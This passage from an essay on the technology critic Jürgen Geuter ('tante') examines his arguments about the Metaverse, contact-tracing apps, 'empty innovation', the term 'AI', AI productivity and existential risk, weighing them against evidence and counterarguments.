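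Klöß and Rauschnabel responded to the point about empty virtual rooms by saying that the real Metaverse did not exist yet. They imagined a three-dimensional internet that runs continuously and in real time. Klöß added that people should be able to take their avatars and possessions from one platform to another. Rauschnabel called existing platforms "proto-metaverses". By this reasoning, we can learn little about the eventual product from either low visitor numbers in 2022 or successful uses of today's headsets.

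Rauschnabel gave many examples of applications. Firefighters train in virtual reality, therapists use it to treat fear of heights, and carmakers test interiors on potential customers before building them. He acknowledged that such applications also work without a Metaverse, which supports Geuter's distinction between the technology and the grand plan. Geuter, who mentioned his post at ART+COM during the hearing, agreed that headsets were standard tools in architecture and design. He was more cautious about training for medicine and maintenance, because the simulations relied too heavily on sight and often could not teach a complex procedure well enough on their own.

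Rauschnabel wanted much more public funding and cited an analysis in which Germany held 4 per cent of the world's best patents in the field and the United States 54 per cent. Geuter doubted that more money would change much, since Meta or Microsoft could buy any successful German company. Rauschnabel reported that American companies had already bought several. Geuter preferred public funding for research into who benefits from such devices and in what circumstances, regardless of who makes the headset. This was sensible advice, though it favoured the kind of work his own studio did.

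The industry has since adopted another name, Web 4.0. In an undated response to a European Commission survey, Bitkom writes of "metaverse/virtual worlds/Web 4.0" and says that Web 4.0 does not exist yet but that its predecessors are already in use and creating value. Klöß defended the Metaverse in almost the same way in 2022, and Geuter's objection to judging a technology by what it might become also applies to Web 4.0.

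## Technical fixes and artificial intelligence

In the spring of 2020, Geuter criticised the contact-tracing apps that many governments were preparing to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. He argued in *Engineering To Death in COVID-19* (tante, 2020) that such apps would cause deaths as a side effect, mostly among poor people. He later made much the same argument about AI.

### How an app creates a "normal"

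The essay describes a belief that tante calls "Tech supremacy", that technology can and should solve any problem. This belief leads the public to wait for engineers and engineers to think that their skills work everywhere. But a pandemic is too complex for an app, so engineers reduce it to a problem they can solve. They replace "How do we get through this?" with "How can two phones register that they were close together?" Bluetooth can help with the second question, but not with who cares for the sick or how people without work keep their homes.

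Once the app exists, a government can claim to have the disease under control, lift the lockdown and cut emergency aid. A hairdresser living on that aid then has to return to work at the salon, whether or not infections have fallen. Her employer may insist that she use the app, although it is officially voluntary. Everyone else is going out again, so she meets far more people than before, while a programmer keeps working from home. All of this can happen even if the app doesn't work. If she dies, her death looks like a software bug that needs a patch, and no politician has to answer for the decision to reopen. tante called this "learned apoliticism".

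Geuter wrote that technology can still be useful in a crisis if it is part of a social and political system that keeps power in check.

Ten days before the essay appeared, he discussed the evidence for the apps in *A scientist's opinion* (2020), an interview with the European Parliament's science-media hub (ESMH). Supporters cited an Oxford estimate that an app could affect the spread of the virus if 60 per cent of people used it. Geuter called the study very theoretical and pointed out that Singapore had an app and still went into lockdown. He thought it extremely dangerous to present an app as the way out, because there were data showing that lockdowns worked but none showing that apps did.

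He was partly right. Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Nature* that the app for England and Wales prevented between roughly 280,000 and 600,000 infections in late 2020, although only about 28 per cent of the population used it regularly, so an app could help well below the 60 per cent mark. But the app was no substitute for a lockdown, since England still went into one that November and another in January.

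The argument about the "normal" fits Germany less well. Smaller shops began to reopen there on 20 April 2020, the day of the interview, and the German app came out only in mid-June, so the pressure to reopen evidently did not depend on an app. The essay's warning about digital immunity passes as a condition of work came closer to what happened. From November 2021, employees in Germany had to show proof of vaccination or recovery to enter their workplace, though by then a vaccine was available and they could show a negative test instead.

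When the interviewer raised privacy, Geuter replied that focusing on it was too narrow. He praised DP-3T, a European design that kept contact data on people's phones, for trying hard to protect anonymity. He was more worried that a notification might cause panic, and that social pressure would eventually leave people no choice about using the app. He also expected the infrastructure to outlast the pandemic because Google and Apple were building contact tracing into their operating systems.

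Google and Apple's decision shows why tante thought privacy was not enough. Germany was debating whether phones or a central server should assess the risk of infection when the companies announced that they would support only the phone-based version. This protected privacy better, but tante complained that engineers at two companies had settled a question the public was still discussing.

### Empty innovation

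Four years later, at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, tante (2024) gave a talk titled *Empty Innovation*, his name for technologies that promise more than they change. His examples were blockchains, the Metaverse and the many start-ups that had promised to be "Uber but for X". He proposed that people "move slow and fix stuff", reversing Facebook's old motto.

In the PROKLA article, Geuter defined an innovation as empty when many organisations introduce the same fashionable thing, see no measurable improvement, and justify it by saying it is innovative. It need not be a machine. His examples include public authorities that suddenly wanted to use Scrum, a method software teams use to organise their own work. He considered workshops with endless sticky notes fairly harmless because at worst they waste an afternoon, but argued that empty innovation wastes much more and can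 crowd out solutions people already know.

Care homes are his clearest example. He attributed their lack of staff mainly to bad working conditions, yet ministries and care providers were spending heavily on AI experiments. His argument is convincing where AI is supposed to replace carers, since a chatbot cannot wash or feed anyone. It is weaker where AI could save carers time on paperwork, a possibility he didn't discuss. Even with that time saved, a home that pays badly may struggle to recruit.

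He made exceptions for some uses of AI. Besides translation, he named object recognition that lets people search their own photos, and systems that help with certain steps in a medical diagnosis. These uses pass his test because people can say what improved.

### The dispute over the word "intelligence"

Geuter was objecting to the term "AI" by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In an article for Zeit Online he called it purely a marketing term that belonged in quotation marks, because the statistical systems it described met hardly any of people's requirements for intelligence. Politicians nevertheless expected AI to secure prosperity, make the state efficient, speed up science and save the climate.

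Two months later Weber and Sonar, in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Medizin, Ethik*, quoted the passage at the start of their preface to a book on AI in medicine. They used it as an example of denying that AI exists, or at least rejecting the concept of intelligence behind it. The quotation supports only the second description, since Geuter accepted that the systems existed and disputed what people called them.

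Their first reply was that Alan Turing had arguably settled the matter in 1950. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test requires no theory of what intelligence is. They wrote that critics had been answering for 70 years that machines lack "true" intelligence, which these critics usually grant only to living beings. Language models can now pass versions of Turing's test, so anyone who accepts it has to call them intelligent in this sense. Geuter could still answer that most people don't mean a convincing imitation when they say "intelligence".

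Weber and Sonar also argued that the dispute was of little practical use. Arguing about whether to say "steam engine" or "heat engine" would not have helped people in the nineteenth century cope with industrialisation. A catchy term can even be useful, because it gets a subject onto the public agenda. They conceded that society has to examine how people talk about AI to set limits on it, but thought that economic and political interests would drive its use anyway.

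The comparison with steam engines does not address part of Geuter's complaint. "Steam engine" describes the machine fairly, but "intelligence" also leads buyers to expect certain abilities. A health ministry offered a "text generator" for care homes will probably ask what text the homes need. If it is offered "artificial intelligence" instead, it may assume that the system can take over a nurse's judgement. The label can therefore affect what people buy, and so the practical effects that Weber and Sonar cared about.

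But the words Geuter prefers can mislead too. In PROKLA, he wrote that language models work like a smartphone keyboard, which suggests the most probable next word, and asked how anyone could find new solutions in data from the past. Language models produce text piece by piece, but developers also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they can find solutions that nobody had written down before. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

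### Who has the power

Geuter joined a panel on AI and democracy at the Elevate festival in Graz on 1 March 2024. According to Elevate Festival's *AI vs. Democracy* (2024), the panel dealt with the power of platform companies, developments in AI and how opponents of democracy use them. The extremism researcher Julia Ebner was to report on the groups she had infiltrated. Geuter and Tabea Glindemann, of the feminist hacker collective Heart of Code, were to challenge the future that AI companies present as inevitable.

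The announcement calls him "Germany's most precise AI critic", in quotation marks but without attribution. The festival's project partner printed the same words in Re-Imagine Europe's *AI vs. Democracy Panel at Elevate 2024* (2024), so they are publicity, not an independent judgement. His remarks on the panel are not on record.

His PROKLA article from the same year gives two reasons why AI shifts power. First, organisations become dependent when they build complex and expensive systems into important work, and often only outside companies can supply these systems. Second, promises about AI give powerful people an excuse to put off difficult decisions. Geuter cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should bet on AI to solve the problem. Geuter replied that people had known for decades that they should rebuild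 the energy system and use less energy, and that the prospect of a future invention was allowing them to do nothing today.

This resembles Geuter's argument about the tracing app, except that the app had to exist before a government could rely on it, while Schmidt is betting on something that AI might do one day.

Some of the details are weaker. Geuter wrote that Microsoft had given up its 2030 climate target because of AI, but the Bloomberg headline he cited says only that AI "imperils" the goal. He also wrote, based on a 2023 estimate, that a request to an AI system used at least ten times as much energy as a web search. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about the same as older estimates for a web search. Total consumption can still grow when each request uses less energy, because people make more requests and long tasks use far more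 energy than short questions.

He also turned against remedies that his own side liked. In slides for a lecture in Vienna, *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* ("Don't believe everything you believe"; tante, 2025), he wrote that transparency without power is "bullshit" and even harmful. Under "decentralisation" he listed Nazis as the downside, presumably because no central authority can keep them out. The lecture was about open innovation, but his point about transparency also undercuts the old post-privacy hope of making the powerful transparent.

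A regulator can read an AI company's published test results without having the power to stop the product. The EU's AI Act, which the Graz panel was to discuss, tries to combine transparency with power. It requires companies to disclose information about their general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

### Does AI pay?

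By September 2026, many German managers felt that they had to invest in AI or fall behind. In the introduction to its interview with Geuter, Surplus wrote that he considers it an economic misunderstanding to think that adopting AI always raises productivity and efficiency, and that he thinks many companies are becoming imitators.

It can make sense for a manager to copy her competitors even when doing so does not benefit the company. If she buys an AI system along with all her competitors and it fails, she can say that everyone made the same mistake, but if she alone refuses and the others pull ahead, she takes the blame.

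Employees face similar pressure. Geuter told Carter that people who depend on their jobs have to show that they are "with the program", so they tell stories about reasonable uses of AI. If Geuter is right, companies cannot find out whether the tools help simply by asking their staff.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It describes an experiment in which 16 software developers were given 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR, the research organisation behind the experiment, reported in February 2026 that newer data pointed to a speed-up, but it could not measure the effect well, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks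 without AI.

Geuter's own figures are older still. In PROKLA, he cited research in which developers with AI assistance had up to 41 per cent more errors in their code, and a report on falling code quality that used 2023 data. He also wrote that AI summaries tested by an Australian financial regulator were so bad that checking and correcting them took longer than writing them from scratch. The regulator's assessors said only that such summaries might create more work, and the model they tested, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

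These results are weak evidence about today's systems. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. People who argue that AI does not pay can no longer claim that it is unable to do the work.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit. This fits Geuter's claim that gains don't follow automatically, but it fits less well with his 2024 statement that no clear added value was visible even for employers.

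Profit is also an imperfect measure of productivity. If a law firm learns to draft contracts in half the time and its rivals do the same, they may all have to lower their prices. The clients then get the benefit, and the firm's profits don't rise even though its lawyers have become more productive. At another firm, profits may not rise because the drafts have to wait for the one partner who approves them, so the firm gets no more work done.

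The headline of the Surplus interview, "AI means more work in the end", is a much stronger claim. The PROKLA article contains two possible reasons for it. First, people have to check everything a machine produces if it sometimes gives false answers and no one knows when. How much work this makes depends on the task. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code in minutes, but someone checking that a summary of a 300-page file omits nothing important may have to read the file. Second, managers may give employees less time because they assume AI has made the work faster. That can happen even in a company whose profits are rising, and McKinsey's figure would not show it.

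Geuter's refusal to use AI does not depend on these numbers. He told Carter that he writes to think and to connect with other people, not because he needs a text. He would rather read something true and full of typos than something polished and meaningless. Better models do not weaken this argument, because he wants to hear from a person. But it applies mainly to writing where readers care who the author is, which they rarely do with texts such as washing machine instructions.

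Geuter was evidently still Research Director of ART+COM when Carter interviewed him. She addressed him by that title, and he used "we" in his answer. The interview must have taken place well after the Bundestag hearing, because she described the Metaverse as abandoned after an investment of about 73 billion dollars.

### AI safety and existential risk

Geuter has said little about the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. In PROKLA, he mentioned the fear that AI could subjugate humanity and called it absurd that the companies building ever larger systems stoked it most. He treated this fear and the promise of paradise as two versions of the same exaggeration, because both assume that AI is the greatest innovation in decades. He is not known to have written or spoken outside his blog about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

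No AI company is known to have answered him, but others, many of whom do not work for AI companies, have argued that the danger should be taken seriously. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and the scholars Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark among those who call for strong safeguards. Of the four, only Hassabis runs an AI company, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is influential in AI safety and in 2024 became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI.

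Knowing a company's motives also does not establish whether its warning is true. The company may want to make its product look powerful, or hope for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It may also sincerely believe that a less careful competitor will build the same system if it stops. Geuter would need a separate reason to think the danger unreal. The reason he gives in PROKLA is that AI consists of statistical systems that recognise and generate patterns. This is less reassuring now that such systems can carry out long tasks on their own.

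The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch summarised the argument for acting early in a 2025 position paper. If AI agents far more capable than people pursued goals that conflict with human ones, they might act too quickly for anyone to stop them. People would have to prevent the danger in advance, because regulating a technology after it has caused harm, as governments usually do, would be too late.

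Geuter warned in 2020 that people must constantly keep power in check to stop technical systems, "or the humans in them", from harming people. He was thinking of rigid systems that work like a bureaucracy, such as an app that decides who may go to work. Such systems can do harm without having goals of their own.
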